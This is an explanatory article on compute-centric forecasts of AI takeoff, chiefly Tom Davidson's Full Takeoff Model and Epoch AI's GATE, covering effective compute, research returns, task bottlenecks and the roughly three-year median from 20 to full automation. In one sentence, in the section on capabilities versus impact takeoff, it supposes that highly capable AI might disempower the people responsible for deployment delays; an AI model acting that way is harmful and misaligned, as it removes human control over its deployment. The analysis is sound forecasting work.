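# Compute-centric models of AI takeoff and the time from partial to full automation

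## What the models forecast and the concepts they use

AI takeoff is the transition from AI having a small influence on the world to AI having an overwhelming one. Compute-centric models estimate how long that transition takes. They treat computation, adjusted for the quality of the algorithms that use it, as the main cause of AI capabilities, and they use equations from growth economics to estimate how fast the supply of this adjusted computation will rise.

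In *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023), written for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), Tom Davidson gave a median estimate of about three years for AI to go from automating a fifth of cognitive work to automating all of it. Epoch AI, which researches trends in AI, wrote the code for his simulation, the Full Takeoff Model, and put it on an interactive website. Epoch AI's *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds* describes the website. In March 2025, Epoch AI published its own model, *GATE* (Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model).

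### Three meanings of takeoff

Davidson's interval from partial to full automation begins when AI could readily automate 20 percent of cognitive tasks and ends when it could readily automate 100 percent. He weights each task by its economic value in 2020. He counts any part of a job that someone could do remotely or that the human brain does as cognitive, so even a plumber's work includes cognitive tasks. Davidson admits that the choice of 20 percent is fairly arbitrary, but AI might pass 5 percent through a few isolated successes such as automated driving, and by 50 percent it might already have transformed the economy. World output was about $100 trillion, and about half of that paid for labour, so the tasks at the starting point are worth roughly $10 trillion a year.

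In his book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom used "takeoff" to mean the time from human-level AI to superintelligence, which is AI that very significantly surpasses people at practically all cognitive tasks. According to AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, Bostrom called a takeoff fast if it lasted minutes to days, moderate if it lasted months or years, and slow if it lasted decades or centuries. This period begins roughly where Davidson's ends. Davidson guesses that it will last less than a year, but he concentrates on the earlier period because he thinks the larger disagreement is about the time from sub-human AI with a huge impact to human-level AI.

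Other writers define takeoff by economic growth. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, proposed calling a takeoff slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year. A four-year doubling means growth of about 19 percent a year. Such a definition is attractive because statisticians already measure output, but output can lag far behind the technology. *A "slow takeoff" might still look fast*, an essay on Christiano's definition, splits the economy into a part that AI drives and everything else. Suppose the AI part starts at 0.1 percent of the rest and doubles every year while the rest stands still. In the fifth year it adds 1.6 percent to total output, which a sizable business cycle could hide; in the tenth year it adds about a third. The growth figures show a sudden break even though the AI part grew at a constant rate.

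A forecast of three years and a forecast of a few days need not conflict, since they may refer to different intervals. This ambiguity is old. Cotton-Barratt and Ord describe takeoff speed, in a single sentence, as the time from near-human-level AI either to AI that far exceeds humans in almost all areas or to a world where AI does almost all economically productive work.

### Effective compute

A FLOP, or floating-point operation, is one elementary step of arithmetic on a computer. Developers use FLOP both to train an AI system and to run it. Better algorithms achieve the same performance with fewer FLOP. Effective compute is the amount of physical computation multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms, so it measures gains from more computation and from better algorithms on one scale.

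Davidson gives the example that one FLOP with 2025 software may be worth ten with 2020 software. A company that uses $10^{25}$ physical FLOP on a training run in 2025 then gets $10^{26}$ effective FLOP, in 2020 units. If it also buys ten times as many chips, it gets $10^{27}$. In the model, these two tenfold gains are interchangeable. A tenfold software gain in five years is a doubling every eighteen months, which is slower than most measured rates. *GATE* cites studies in which the computation needed for a given benchmark score halved every 9 to 16 months, which would give a gain of between 13 and 100 times over five years.

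For the largest training run in the world, the quantity that drives Davidson's forecast, the accounting is

$$\text{effective compute} = \text{software} \times \frac{\text{FLOP}}{\$} \times \$\ \text{spent on FLOP}.$$

Because the three factors multiply, their growth rates add, so Davidson can forecast algorithms, chip prices and budgets separately and sum the results. His "effective FLOP gap" is how much more effective compute it takes to train AI that can do 100 percent of tasks than AI that can do 20 percent. He measures it in orders of magnitude (OOMs), which are factors of ten.

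Both models rest on the strong assumption that some amount of computation, however large, would have been enough to train AGI (AI that can perform about 100 percent of cognitive tasks as well as a human professional) with 2020 algorithms, and that later ideas only reduce the amount needed. Neither model includes data as a separate input.

### What AI could readily automate

Davidson's milestones concern which tasks in the economy AI could readily automate, even if people don't allow it to. AI could readily automate a task if the AI is capable of it, there is enough computing power to run copies in place of everyone who now does the task, and the organisations concerned could profitably make the necessary engineering and workflow changes within a year if they made it a priority.

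Suppose AI can handle insurance claims. If insurers would need eight months to rebuild their systems around it, the task counts as one AI can readily automate today, even if cautious managers or regulators delay the change for a decade. If the rebuilding would take three years, the task does not count. If the world's chips could run only enough copies of the AI to replace a tenth of the clerks, AI can "readily perform" the task, in Davidson's vocabulary, but cannot yet readily automate it.

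Davidson separates capabilities takeoff, which his model forecasts, from impact takeoff, the speed at which AI changes the world. He generally expects impact takeoff to be slower, because human caution and other factors delay deployment. But AI well above human intelligence might remove these delays, either by speeding up deployment or by disempowering the people responsible for them, and most of the impact would then come very quickly.

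The standard is hard to observe, and Davidson lists the difficulty of measuring the share of tasks as a weakness. In 2023 he judged that AI could readily automate less than 1 percent of cognitive tasks, based on estimates of the AI market at $10 billion to $100 billion. But market size reflects deployment, and under his definition the share of tasks AI could readily automate can be much larger than the share it has been deployed to do.

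### The research equation

To forecast algorithms and chips, both models need a rule that turns research effort into progress. They use one that goes back to the economist Charles Jones in 1995:

$$\frac{\dot A}{A} = \theta\, E^{\lambda} A^{-\phi}$$

Here $A$ is the efficiency of a technology, measured in effective FLOP per physical FLOP for software and in FLOP per dollar for hardware. The left side, $\dot A/A$, is the proportional growth rate of $A$. $E$ is research input, and $\theta$ is a constant that sets the overall scale.

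The exponent $\lambda$ (lambda) describes crowding, which occurs when researchers duplicate one another's work. If $\lambda$ is 1, doubling the research staff doubles the pace of progress; if it is 0.5, doubling the pace takes four times the staff. The exponent $\phi$ (phi) describes how the supply of ideas changes as a field advances, with a positive value meaning that each improvement makes the next one harder to find. Economists call the model semi-endogenous in that case. Technology improves through research inside the model, but growth keeps slowing unless the research effort keeps increasing.

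How much progress does a growing effort buy? Suppose research input grows at a steady rate $g_E$. Efficiency can grow at a steady rate $g_A$ only if the two powers in the equation offset each other, which requires $\lambda g_E = \phi g_A$. Hence $g_A = r\,g_E$, with

$$r = \frac{\lambda}{\phi}.$$

The returns to research are the number of times efficiency doubles each time cumulative research input doubles. When research input grows at a steady rate, annual and cumulative input double in the same amount of time. Davidson's fits to historical data give returns of about 5 for hardware and about 1.25 for software. The software figure relies on an estimate of past spending that he calls shaky.

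While people do the research, nothing special happens at $r = 1$. A higher value simply means faster progress. The threshold matters once AI does the research, because efficiency then feeds back into research input. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* works through the simplest case, in which AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips $c$. Software that is twice as efficient lets the same chips do twice as much research, so $E = cA$, and the equation becomes

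$$\frac{\dot A}{A} = \theta\, c^{\lambda} A^{\lambda-\phi}.$$

If $r$ is above 1, then $\lambda$ is larger than $\phi$, and the growth rate rises with every improvement. With $\lambda = 1$ and $\phi = 0.5$, so that $r = 2$, each doubling of efficiency takes about 71 percent as long as the one before. If the first takes twelve months, the second takes eight and a half and the third six, and the infinite series of doublings takes about 41 months in total. With $\phi = 2$, $r$ is 0.5 and each doubling takes twice as long as the one before. If the first takes one year, the second takes two and the third four, so the growth rate falls toward zero even though AI still does all the research.

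*GATE* puts ceilings on both hardware and software because no real technology becomes infinitely efficient. Below any such ceiling, $r$ determines whether progress speeds up or slows down. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* describes the same two opposing effects in words: feedback from more powerful AI researchers and diminishing returns to software research.

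Evidence on whether $r$ exceeds the threshold of 1 is limited. Epoch AI's best data come from Stockfish, an open-source chess engine whose developers record the gain from each change and the number of tests behind it. These data give an $r$ of 0.83 with a standard error of 0.15, which is below 1 but not clearly so. The median estimates for four other kinds of software are above 1, but each relies on a single average growth rate. Some of those figures also measure training efficiency, whereas the feedback loop depends on how efficiently the AI systems doing the research run.

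Another problem with $E = cA$ is that it treats cognitive labour as the only input to research. Software researchers also run experiments on chips, and better algorithms may not greatly reduce the compute those experiments need. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) therefore replaces $E$ with a mixture of research compute and cognitive labour. (It also writes the equation for $\dot A$, not $\dot A/A$, so its $\phi$ equals one minus the $\phi$ above.) The other equation the models share describes how well abundant labour can make up for scarce compute in that mixture.

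### Why unautomated tasks limit output

Suppose AI takes over half of all tasks and does them almost for free. Output does not become unlimited, because the other half still needs people. Growth economists represent this with a production function that has a constant elasticity of substitution (CES). *GATE* applies it to a continuous range of labour tasks, numbered from 0 to 1:

$$Y = \left(\int_0^1 T_i^{\rho}\,di\right)^{1/\rho}, \qquad \rho < 0$$

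$T_i$ is the amount of task $i$ that people and AI together complete, and $Y$ is the combined output of all the tasks. *GATE* then combines $Y$ with physical capital and natural resources to get total output. The substitution parameter $\rho$ (rho) sets how far more of one task can make up for less of another. At $\rho = 1$ the tasks would be perfect substitutes. As $\rho$ falls further below zero, the scarcest task increasingly determines $Y$. Davidson's best guess for $\rho$ is −0.5, based on evidence he calls only weakly relevant.

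In the earlier case where AI has taken over half the tasks, people move to the remaining half, so each of those tasks has twice as many people. If AI also doubles the work done on its half, total output doubles. Running more copies of the AI raises $T_i$ for the automated tasks. Because $\rho$ is negative, $T_i^{\rho}$ shrinks towards zero as $T_i$ grows, so with unlimited AI the automated tasks add nothing to the sum and the human tasks alone determine output. When a share $x$ of tasks is automated, Davidson's formula implies that output rises by a factor between $1/(1-x)$ and $1/(1-x)^{1-1/\rho}$. The table gives output as a multiple of its level before automation, and the last column applies the formula to a stronger bottleneck than he assumes.

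| Share of tasks automated | AI only matches human output per task | Unlimited AI, ρ = −0.5 | Unlimited AI, ρ = −2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.25 | 1.95 | 1.4 |
| 50% | 2 | 8 | 2.8 |
| 75% | 4 | 64 | 8 |
| 90% | 10 | 1,000 | 32 |

The choice of $\rho$ has little effect on the ceiling at 20 percent automation but a very large effect at 90 percent. The same is true of the assumption that displaced workers move freely to the remaining work. If no workers could move, the ceiling at $\rho = -0.5$ would be 4 instead of 8 at 50 percent automation, and 100 instead of 1,000 at 90 percent. *GATE* lets users choose between these two extremes.

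*Description of the Full Takeoff Model* also divides research into tasks. It uses three CES functions, one each for goods and services, hardware research and software research. The last two produce the research input $E$, which creates a feedback loop. More effective compute automates more research tasks and so raises $E$, which improves efficiency and thus increases effective compute. Davidson also reserves a fixed share of tasks for machines and equipment, or in software research for the chips that run experiments. Neither people nor AI can perform these tasks, so they remain a limit even after full automation. In *GATE*, research input is the money invested in research, and automation affects it by enlarging the economy.

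### From Bio Anchors to GATE

The compute-centric approach took its present form in Ajeya Cotra's *Draft report on AI timelines* (2020), usually called Bio Anchors. Cotra estimated how much computation it would take to train transformative AI with 2020 algorithms, using biological comparisons such as the computation a human brain performs in a lifetime or evolution performed to produce one. She spread her probability over several of these anchors and, according to Epoch AI's summary, kept 10 percent for the possibility that all of them are far too low. Her forecast date was when better algorithms, cheaper chips and bigger budgets would together meet the requirement. Davidson kept the requirement but replaced Cotra's extrapolated trends, such as a doubling of FLOP per dollar every 2.5 years, with the research equation. He also added partial automation along the way, as in earlier growth models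 by Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones. With the same distribution of training requirements, his median year for AGI was 2043, compared with 2053 for Bio Anchors. *GATE* adopted Davidson's effective FLOP gap and his link from training compute to the share of tasks automated. Davidson had assumed how fast spending would rise once the world noticed what AI was worth, whereas *GATE* derives spending from a hypothetical planner who weighs consumption now against consumption later.

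## The distance from 20 to 100 percent of tasks in the 2023 model

Davidson splits his forecast into a distance and a speed. The distance is the effective FLOP gap between AI that can readily perform 20 percent of cognitive tasks and AGI. The speed is the rate at which the effective compute in the world's largest training run grows. With both measured in OOMs, the time from partial to full automation is roughly

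$$\text{takeoff time (years)} = \frac{\text{effective FLOP gap (OOMs)}}{\text{average speed (OOMs per year)}}$$

Davidson's best guess for the gap between 20 and 100 percent of tasks is 4 OOMs, a factor of 10,000. In his central case, training AGI takes $10^{36}$ effective FLOP, so training AI that can perform 20 percent of tasks takes $10^{32}$. He interpolates between these two points for the intermediate shares, as he explains in his announcement of the work, *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*.

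The simplest version of the calculation counts only human investment and ignores any help that AI gives to AI research. Davidson compares it to a world where people use their AI systems only for demonstrations. The calculation also assumes there are always enough chips to automate every task AI can perform.

### Evidence on the size of the gap

The roboticist Hans Moravec pictured human abilities as a landscape and AI as a rising flood, with arithmetic in the lowlands and science among the peaks. In Davidson's version, the area of land represents the economic value of tasks. The gap is how much further the water must rise to cover all the land after it has covered 20 percent. Nobody has measured how capable AI must be to perform the hardest tasks, so Davidson relies on indirect evidence.

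The gap cannot be larger than the distance from existing systems to AGI. The largest known training run in July 2022 used about $3 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP. If AGI takes $10^{36}$ FLOP with 2020 algorithms, the gap must be below about 11.5 OOMs. (Davidson's summary gives 7.5, apparently an error; the full *Takeoff speeds report* has 12.) Davidson then lowers the ceiling to 9 OOMs, because he thinks that even a 300-fold larger run, of about $10^{27}$ FLOP, would not have produced AI able to do a fifth of cognitive work. Both estimates behind this ceiling are uncertain. The $10^{27}$ figure comes from reading papers and trying out language models, and the $10^{36}$ figure is the Bio Anchors median for transformative AI, plus one OOM because AGI is harder. If AGI needs only $10^{30}$ FLOP, Davidson's best guess for the gap falls to 2 or 3 OOMs.

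Davidson's comparison of OpenAI's GPT-2 and GPT-3 gives a larger number than his final estimate. GPT-3 used about 300 times as much effective compute as GPT-2, or 2.5 OOMs. Davidson guesses that AI able to do 20 percent of language tasks would need two more improvements of that size to do all of them, or 5 OOMs in total. This guess is based on one person's impression of two systems, and he admits that people may be bad at noticing differences between systems much less intelligent than they are. He also thinks that better ways of dividing compute between model size and training data would reduce the figure to about 4 OOMs.

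Comparing kinds of task is more direct, since the gap exists because some tasks are harder for AI than others. Lukas Finnveden extrapolated how larger GPT models would score on a set of language benchmarks. On his projections, the easiest benchmark passes 90 percent about 4 to 5 OOMs before the hardest. Davidson lowers this figure to account for more efficient training, then adds 2 OOMs because jobs are much more varied than language tests, which gives about 5. He also compares the language model GPT-1 with AlphaStar, an AI of similar size that plays the video game *StarCraft II* and took about 4 OOMs more computation to train. If some jobs need AI trained like AlphaStar and others only need a language model, the gap could be as wide as 8 OOMs.

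A comparison with human brains gives a much smaller gap, about 2 OOMs. From studies of brain volume and IQ, Davidson concludes that a 10 percent larger brain might add about 4.5 IQ points. A tenfold increase is about 24 successive 10 percent increases, so it would add about 110 points, enough to go from an IQ of 45 to 155. He assumes that this range covers the distance from less than 20 percent of tasks to all of them, and that AI models gain as much from size as brains do. A model ten times larger needs about 100 times more training computation, because it does more work on each piece of data and needs more data.

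Each step is doubtful. The studies compare people whose brains differ in size by far less than a factor of ten, and Davidson calls his own extrapolation heroic. People with larger brains do not get more years to learn, so the computation for learning might rise only tenfold, which halves the gap to 1 OOM. The argument also treats AI as a person whose IQ gradually rises from low to genius level, but even a pocket calculator can multiply seven-digit numbers, which someone with an IQ of 45 cannot do. AI that is far better than people at some tasks and far worse at others could take over a fifth of the work long before it could take over the rest. Comparisons between species have the same weakness, and their results depend heavily on the animal: chimpanzees give a gap of 1 to 2 OOMs and rats 4 to 6.

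The difficulty of automating part of a job is a reason to expect a smaller gap, though it doesn't show how much smaller. Suppose AI can write a presentation from a plan, but only if the plan is in a format that nobody in the office uses. Rearranging the work to suit the AI may take more work than it saves until the AI can handle nearly the whole job. Davidson illustrates this with 100 basic tasks and many jobs that each require 90 of them. If employers can use AI in a job only once it can do 80 of those 90, very little automation happens until AI can do most of the 100 tasks, and then nearly all the jobs follow at about the same time. His definition strengthens the effect, because a task counts only if organisations could adapt to the AI within a year.

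Long-horizon training is a reason to expect a larger gap. Horizon length, a concept from Bio Anchors, is roughly how long a model has to think for each data point it learns from. If a horizon of ten seconds is enough for 20 percent of tasks but AGI needs a month, each data point for AGI takes about 260,000 times as much compute, so the gap is more than 5 OOMs. If the horizons are one second and one year, the gap is 7.5 OOMs. Davidson puts little weight on this because the concept's usefulness is disputable and he does not know whether developers would train the two systems on such different horizons.

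### From the evidence to 4 OOMs

In the *Takeoff speeds report*, Davidson scores each piece of evidence from 1 to 5 according to how much weight he gives it.

| Evidence | Implied gap | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Compute needed to train AGI | Below about 11.5 OOMs | 5 |
| Limits of AI in 2022 | Below about 9 OOMs | 3 |
| Differences between kinds of task | About 5 OOMs | 4 |
| Progress within one kind of task, such as GPT-2 to GPT-3 | About 5 OOMs | 3 |
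| Brain size and IQ in people | 2 to 3 OOMs | 3 |
| Brain size across species | About 3 OOMs | 2 |
| Long-horizon training | Above 5 OOMs | 2 |
| Difficulty of partial automation | Smaller, no number | 4 |

He based his best guess partly on a weighted average. The five rows that contain an estimate average 4.2 OOMs, using 2.5 for brain size and IQ and 5 for long-horizon training. The difficulty of partial automation lowers that figure slightly. He considers anything from 1 to 8 OOMs plausible, but a gap below about 2 would be hard to reconcile with how gradually AI has improved with more training, and one well above 5 with how much people seem to gain from slightly larger brains.

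A reviewer of Davidson's draft objects to averaging these figures. According to *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions*, several of them are lower bounds, and the right way to combine lower bounds is to take the largest. If one witness saw at least 100 people in a hall and another saw at least 500, the hall held at least 500 people, not the average of 300. The IQ argument gives a lower bound because it describes a path on which AI improves as people do, and the unevenness of AI's abilities can only lengthen that path. The reviewer also doubts that progress within a single field is relevant, since AI has passed the best humans in some fields and barely started in others.

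This objection is strong against the brain comparisons, which bring the average down from 5 to about 4. It is weaker against the figure of 4 itself, because the average leaves out the difficulty of partial automation, which also favours a small gap. The reviewer accepts that this difficulty matters but would model it as a delay in deployment rather than as a smaller gap. None of the evidence can distinguish a gap of 4 OOMs from one of 3 or 6. Scott Alexander, who retells the argument in *Davidson on takeoff speeds*, calls the considerations "hand-wavy", and Davidson presents them as only weakly informative.

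### How fast effective compute grows

The speed of crossing the gap is the sum of the growth rates of software, chip efficiency and spending. Davidson uses continuous rates, for which 230 percent a year is one OOM a year. In Bio Anchors, each of the three grows at about 28 percent a year at first, for a total of 84 percent, or 0.36 OOMs a year. At that rate, a gap of 4 OOMs would take 11 years to cross. After spending reaches its limit, the total drops to 59 percent, and the same gap would take 15 years.

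Davidson expects investment to grow faster than this because he thinks AI short of AGI could add tens of trillions of dollars a year to world output, while investment in AI was only tens of billions when he wrote. His model assumes that companies and governments "wake up" to this difference once AI could readily automate 6 percent of cognitive tasks. The crossing begins at 20 percent, already past that threshold, so the faster growth rates apply from the start.

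| Component | Annual growth after wake-up | OOMs per year |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity of chips the world buys | 22% | 0.10 |
| Share of those chips used in the largest training run | 75% until it reaches a limit | 0.33 |
| Chip efficiency (FLOP per dollar) | About 25% at first, then rising | 0.11, then rising |
| Software | 31% | 0.13 |

He describes these figures as "wild guesses informed by weakly relevant empirical data". For the quantity of chips, the data are the recent growth of the chipmaker TSMC, the expansion of munitions production in the Second World War, and the two to five years it takes to build a chip factory. He averages the growth rates these imply. A chip supply chain is far more complicated than a munitions industry, but he would be surprised by growth below 10 percent if the world were trying its hardest to make more chips.

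The largest training run can also grow without new chips if its developer uses a larger share of the existing ones. Davidson thinks the realistic maximum is about 10 percent of the computation that all the world's chips could do in a year, such as 30 percent of the chips for four months. In 2022 the largest run was 3 to 4 OOMs below that maximum. He expected rising training budgets to narrow the gap to 1 to 2 OOMs by 2030. He argues that the share would rise tenfold every two years, a growth rate of about 110 percent, but his totals use 75 percent, which is a tenfold rise every three years.

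For chip efficiency and software, he forecasts research spending and multiplies the growth in cumulative spending by the returns to research, which are about 5 for hardware. After wake-up, he expects annual spending on hardware research to grow at 17 percent instead of about 4 percent, based partly on American defence and civilian research after the Second World War. If cumulative spending also grew at 17 percent, chip efficiency would grow at 88 percent. But one year's spending is small compared with everything spent before, so the growth rate of cumulative spending takes about eight years to pass 10 percent. At that point, chip efficiency grows at about 52 percent.

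Software research was already growing quickly, and Davidson expects its growth to rise only from 20 to 25 percent a year. His estimate of the returns to that research matters more. On an image-recognition benchmark, researchers halved the computation needed for a fixed score every 16 months between 2012 and 2020. Combined with a rough count of researchers in that field, this gives returns of about 2.5. Davidson halves the figure to 1.25, following Cotra, who argued that researchers get quick feedback on such a benchmark and would be less efficient at reducing the computation needed for something nobody has done before. With the unadjusted figure, software would grow at about 62 percent a year instead of 31.

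The reviewer thinks the multiplication may understate progress in software. It treats a better algorithm as making each FLOP worth a fixed multiple of its previous value, but that multiple could grow with the size of the training run. The reviewer cites measurements by Droppo and Elibol showing that the transformer, the neural network design used in GPT models, had a greater advantage over the older LSTM design at larger scales. If that pattern continued from training runs of $10^{24}$ FLOP to $10^{36}$ FLOP, the advantage would become about 150 times larger, so the model would miss about 2 OOMs of progress from this one change. That is half of Davidson's best-guess gap, though the estimate extrapolates a single comparison across 12 OOMs.

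### How long the crossing takes

Davidson's toy calculation uses a gap of 4 OOMs and assumes that 1 OOM can come from using a larger share of the world's chips. The other components have to supply the remaining 3, at an average of about 0.4 OOMs a year: 0.10 from more chips, 0.13 from software and about 0.17 from chip efficiency as it speeds up. At that rate, 3 OOMs take 7.5 years, which Davidson rounds to 8.

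The share of chips rises alongside everything else, so its rise adds no time. Effective compute grows by about 0.7 OOMs a year while the share rises, which covers about 2 OOMs in the first three years. After the share reaches its limit, the other 2 OOMs take about five years. The inconsistency in how fast the share rises therefore doesn't change the eight-year total, as long as the share reaches its limit before AI can do 100 percent of tasks.

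The rising share matters much more if the gap is small. With a gap of 2 OOMs, it supplies half the distance, and the crossing takes only two or three years. In the *Takeoff speeds report*, Davidson describes an extreme case in which one company buys most of the output of TSMC or Nvidia for a year and trains a system with 100 times as much computation as any before it. If the gap were 2 OOMs or less, that purchase could take AI from 20 to 100 percent of tasks. Developers who had already scaled up their training runs before AI reached 20 percent could no longer make that jump, although Davidson notes that scaling up early has its own risks, such as bringing wake-up forward.

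Davidson's slides, *What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?*, also divide the gap by the speed of crossing it, but with different numbers. In the median case, a gap of 3.5 OOMs at 1.3 OOMs a year takes about three years. In the aggressive case, 1 OOM at 2 OOMs a year takes half a year, and in the conservative case, 8 OOMs at 0.5 OOMs a year takes 16 years. The longest time is 32 times the shortest. The gap accounts for a factor of eight and the speed for a factor of four, so uncertainty about the gap matters more than uncertainty about the speed.

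The median speed of 1.3 OOMs a year is about three times the 0.4 in the toy calculation, and only part of the difference comes from AI helping with research. Over the decade before the slides, effective compute in the largest training runs grew by about 1 OOM a year: 0.5 from spending, 0.1 from cheaper computation and 0.4 from better algorithms. For the period between 20 and 100 percent, Davidson lowers spending growth to 0.3 because budgets and chip supplies are limited, and he doubles the other two rates because AI will speed up research. Without that doubling, the speed would be 0.8, and 3.5 OOMs would take a little over four years. Most of the drop from eight years to three therefore comes from a slightly smaller gap and faster progress by people, especially in algorithms, where the slides start from three times the toy calculation's rate. The doubling is only a rough guess in the slides,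 whereas the Full Takeoff Model calculates the speed-up from the share of research tasks that AI has taken over.

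## How automation shortens the crossing to about three years in the 2023 model

The eight-year calculation assumes that people build AI but never use it. The Full Takeoff Model instead runs in short time steps, and the AI available in one step contributes to research and investment in the next.

### One step of the simulation

The model begins each step by converting the effective compute in the largest training run into the share of tasks that AI can automate. In the code for Davidson's best-guess scenario, automation begins at $10^{30}$ effective FLOP and reaches 5 percent of tasks at about $10^{30.6}$, 20 percent at $10^{32}$, half at about $10^{33.7}$ and all of them at $10^{36}$. The code interpolates between these points on a logarithmic scale.

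The model then checks whether the world has enough chips to run the AI in place of the people who do those tasks, and there are nearly always enough. Under his best guesses, running one AGI takes about $10^{16}$ FLOP per second, and by the time anyone can train an AGI, the world's chips could run about ten trillion copies. A shortage occurs only if AGI is so easy to train that it arrives while the stock of chips is still small.

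The automated share enters the model's three production functions. In research, AI multiplies the effect of rising human investment. If companies double the people and equipment in chip research while AI doubles what that research achieves, research input rises fourfold. The research equation then calculates how much this input improves the efficiency of chips and algorithms.

Automating goods and services increases the budget for training AI. Without AI, world output in the model grows by about 3 percent a year. If automation raises that to 7 percent, spending on the largest training run grows 4 percentage points faster, because developers spend a given share of a larger economy. Davidson leaves out AI's effect on research in other fields, which would raise output further. Better software, cheaper computation and a bigger budget make the largest training run larger, so AI can do more tasks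 and the cycle repeats.

### How much a given share of automation adds

At 50 percent automation and $\rho = -0.5$, the CES formula gives a rise in output of between 2 and 8 times. The lower limit is $1/(1-x)$. The upper limit follows from dropping the automated tasks from the CES sum and giving each remaining task $1/(1-x)$ times as many people:

$$Y = \left[(1-x)\left(\frac{1}{1-x}\right)^{\rho}\right]^{1/\rho} = \frac{1}{(1-x)^{1-1/\rho}}$$

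At $\rho = -0.5$ the exponent is 3, so the upper limit is the cube of the lower one. The number of AI copies determines where output falls between these limits. Output rises by a factor of 4.6 if AI does ten times as much of each automated task as people do of each remaining task, and by a factor of 6.6 if it does a hundred times as much. Davidson expects many copies in research. After wake-up, the share of the world's computation that runs AI for software research rises quickly to a cap of about 20 percent.

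The same formula applies to research input. *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* estimates that automating 20 percent of the cognitive tasks in AI research would make progress about 1.3 times as fast, and automating 40 percent about 1.8 times. These guesses are near the bottom of the formula's range, which goes up to 1.95 and 4.6 for the two cases. They are low partly because of crowding. The formula also describes only the immediate gain, which fades as research uses up the easier improvements, unless AI keeps taking over more tasks.

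The tasks reserved for machines and equipment limit the gain even after full automation. Davidson's "wild guess" is that unlimited AGIs working with the existing stock of equipment would multiply world output by about 6 and hardware research by about 100. The *Takeoff speeds report* gives about 4 for output. The large gap between output and research comes from a thought experiment in which billions of copies of the best human minds run at a hundred times human speed. They could plausibly do far more research, but without new technology they could not increase the supply of goods and services by nearly as much. If chip research depends on laboratories and fabrication equipment as heavily as the wider economy depends on its machines, the 100-fold limit is far too high, and chips would improve more slowly in the last part of the crossing.

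In software research, the corresponding limit is the physical computation available for experiments, which better algorithms do not increase in the model.

### From eight years to three

When Davidson runs the full simulation without any AI automation, the crossing takes about 12 years, compared with 8 in the toy calculation. The simulation includes complications that the toy calculation leaves out, such as crowding in research and a delay before better chip designs reach production. It also distinguishes the chips made in a year from the much larger stock already in use, whose growth lags when production speeds up.

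Adding automation cuts the 12 years to about 5. He notes that this reduction, by a factor of roughly 2.5, is strikingly close to what a very simple model gives. If equal steps in OOMs automate equal shares of tasks, which is nearly true of his best-guess scenario, and progress speeds up by the lower limit, $1/(1-x)$, then the time each step takes is proportional to the share of tasks left to people. That share falls from 80 percent to zero during the crossing, so it averages 40 percent, and the crossing takes 40 percent as long as it would without AI. With the upper limit instead, it would take about 13 percent as long.

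By the same arithmetic, the first quarter of the distance takes 44 percent of the time and the last quarter only 6 percent. Someone who extrapolated from the pace just after AI passed 20 percent would badly overestimate how long the rest would take.

The remaining two years come from replacing single best guesses with ranges. Some combinations of values imply that AI could already have automated more than 1 percent of the economy or 5 percent of AI research when the model was built. Davidson excludes these combinations by redrawing every value except the AGI training requirement. The excluded combinations usually pair a wide gap with a low training requirement, so the median gap falls from 4 to 3.3 OOMs and the median takeoff falls to about 4 years. The narrower gap alone would explain this takeoff time, since crossing 3.3 OOMs at the best-guess average speed takes 4.1 years.

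The ranges also allow for AI research being much easier to automate than the rest of the economy. Programming has plentiful training data and needs little physical work, and AI researchers know their own tasks best. If AI can do 40 percent of research tasks by the time it can do 20 percent of tasks in the economy, progress is faster from the start of the crossing. Including this possibility lowers the median to about 3 years.

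### The spread of outcomes

Epoch AI ran a Monte Carlo analysis, repeating the simulation 10,000 times with different inputs. For most inputs, Davidson had chosen a conservative, a best-guess and an aggressive value. Half of the draws fall between the conservative value and the best guess and half between the best guess and the aggressive value, spread evenly on a logarithmic scale. The inputs are correlated, so runs with high training requirements tend to have wider gaps and slower growth in investment, and fast growth of spending in one area of AI usually goes with fast growth in the others. Davidson suspects that he made these correlations too strong, which would exaggerate the extremes, but keeping each input within its chosen range has the opposite effect.

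The training requirements follow the Bio Anchors distribution, shifted up by one order of magnitude for AGI, but he lowered the probability that AGI needs more computation than evolution used from 10 to 4 percent. Some people consider requirements near $10^{36}$ FLOP high, so he repeated the analysis with a median of about $10^{31}$. The table gives the number of years it takes to go from automating 20 percent of tasks to automating 100 percent, in the general economy and in AI research. The last two columns use his own adjusted beliefs.

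| Percentile | Economy, main run | AI research, main run | Economy, lower requirements | AI research, lower requirements | Economy, Davidson's beliefs | AI research, Davidson's beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.8 | 1.6 | 0.5 | 1.7 | 0.3 | 1 |
| 20% | 1.2 | 2.2 | 0.7 | 2.2 | 0.8 | 2 |
| 50% | 2.9 | 4.3 | 1.7 | 3.7 | 3 | 5 |
| 80% | 7.6 | 9.6 | 3.9 | 6.4 | 10 | 12 |
| 90% | 12.5 | 14.6 | 6.1 | 9.1 | 20 | 25 |

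The often-quoted three years is the median of a very wide distribution. In the main run, the 90th percentile is about 16 times the 10th. The *Description of the Full Takeoff Model* gives a median of 3.6 years, but the difference is trivial compared with that spread.

All the simulated figures exclude runs that don't reach full automation by 2100. In the main run, the median date for full automation is 2043, the 80th percentile is 2070, and the 90th is 2100 or later, so between a tenth and a fifth of the runs are excluded. The excluded runs probably have very high training requirements, which also tend to come with wide gaps. Including them would lengthen the slow end of the distribution.

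Takeoffs of less than a year mostly happen when the gap is small and the largest training run still uses a tiny fraction of the world's chips. It also helps if much of AI research is automated at the start. Low training requirements make a small gap more likely, and they let the crossing start before training runs have grown to their maximum share of chips. This is why the median falls to 1.7 years in the second analysis. The low requirement assumed there is plausible, since *Takeoff speeds update*, a later rerun of the model, lowers the requirement to about $10^{32}$ on the grounds that AI could already do some research tasks.

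The simulation also produces a forecast of how fast things change as full automation approaches. These are the median doubling times in years, which Davidson calculated separately for each quantity:

| Time before full automation | Software efficiency | FLOP per dollar | World output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 2.9 | 3.1 | 21.1 |
| 5 years | 2.4 | 2.7 | 8.4 |
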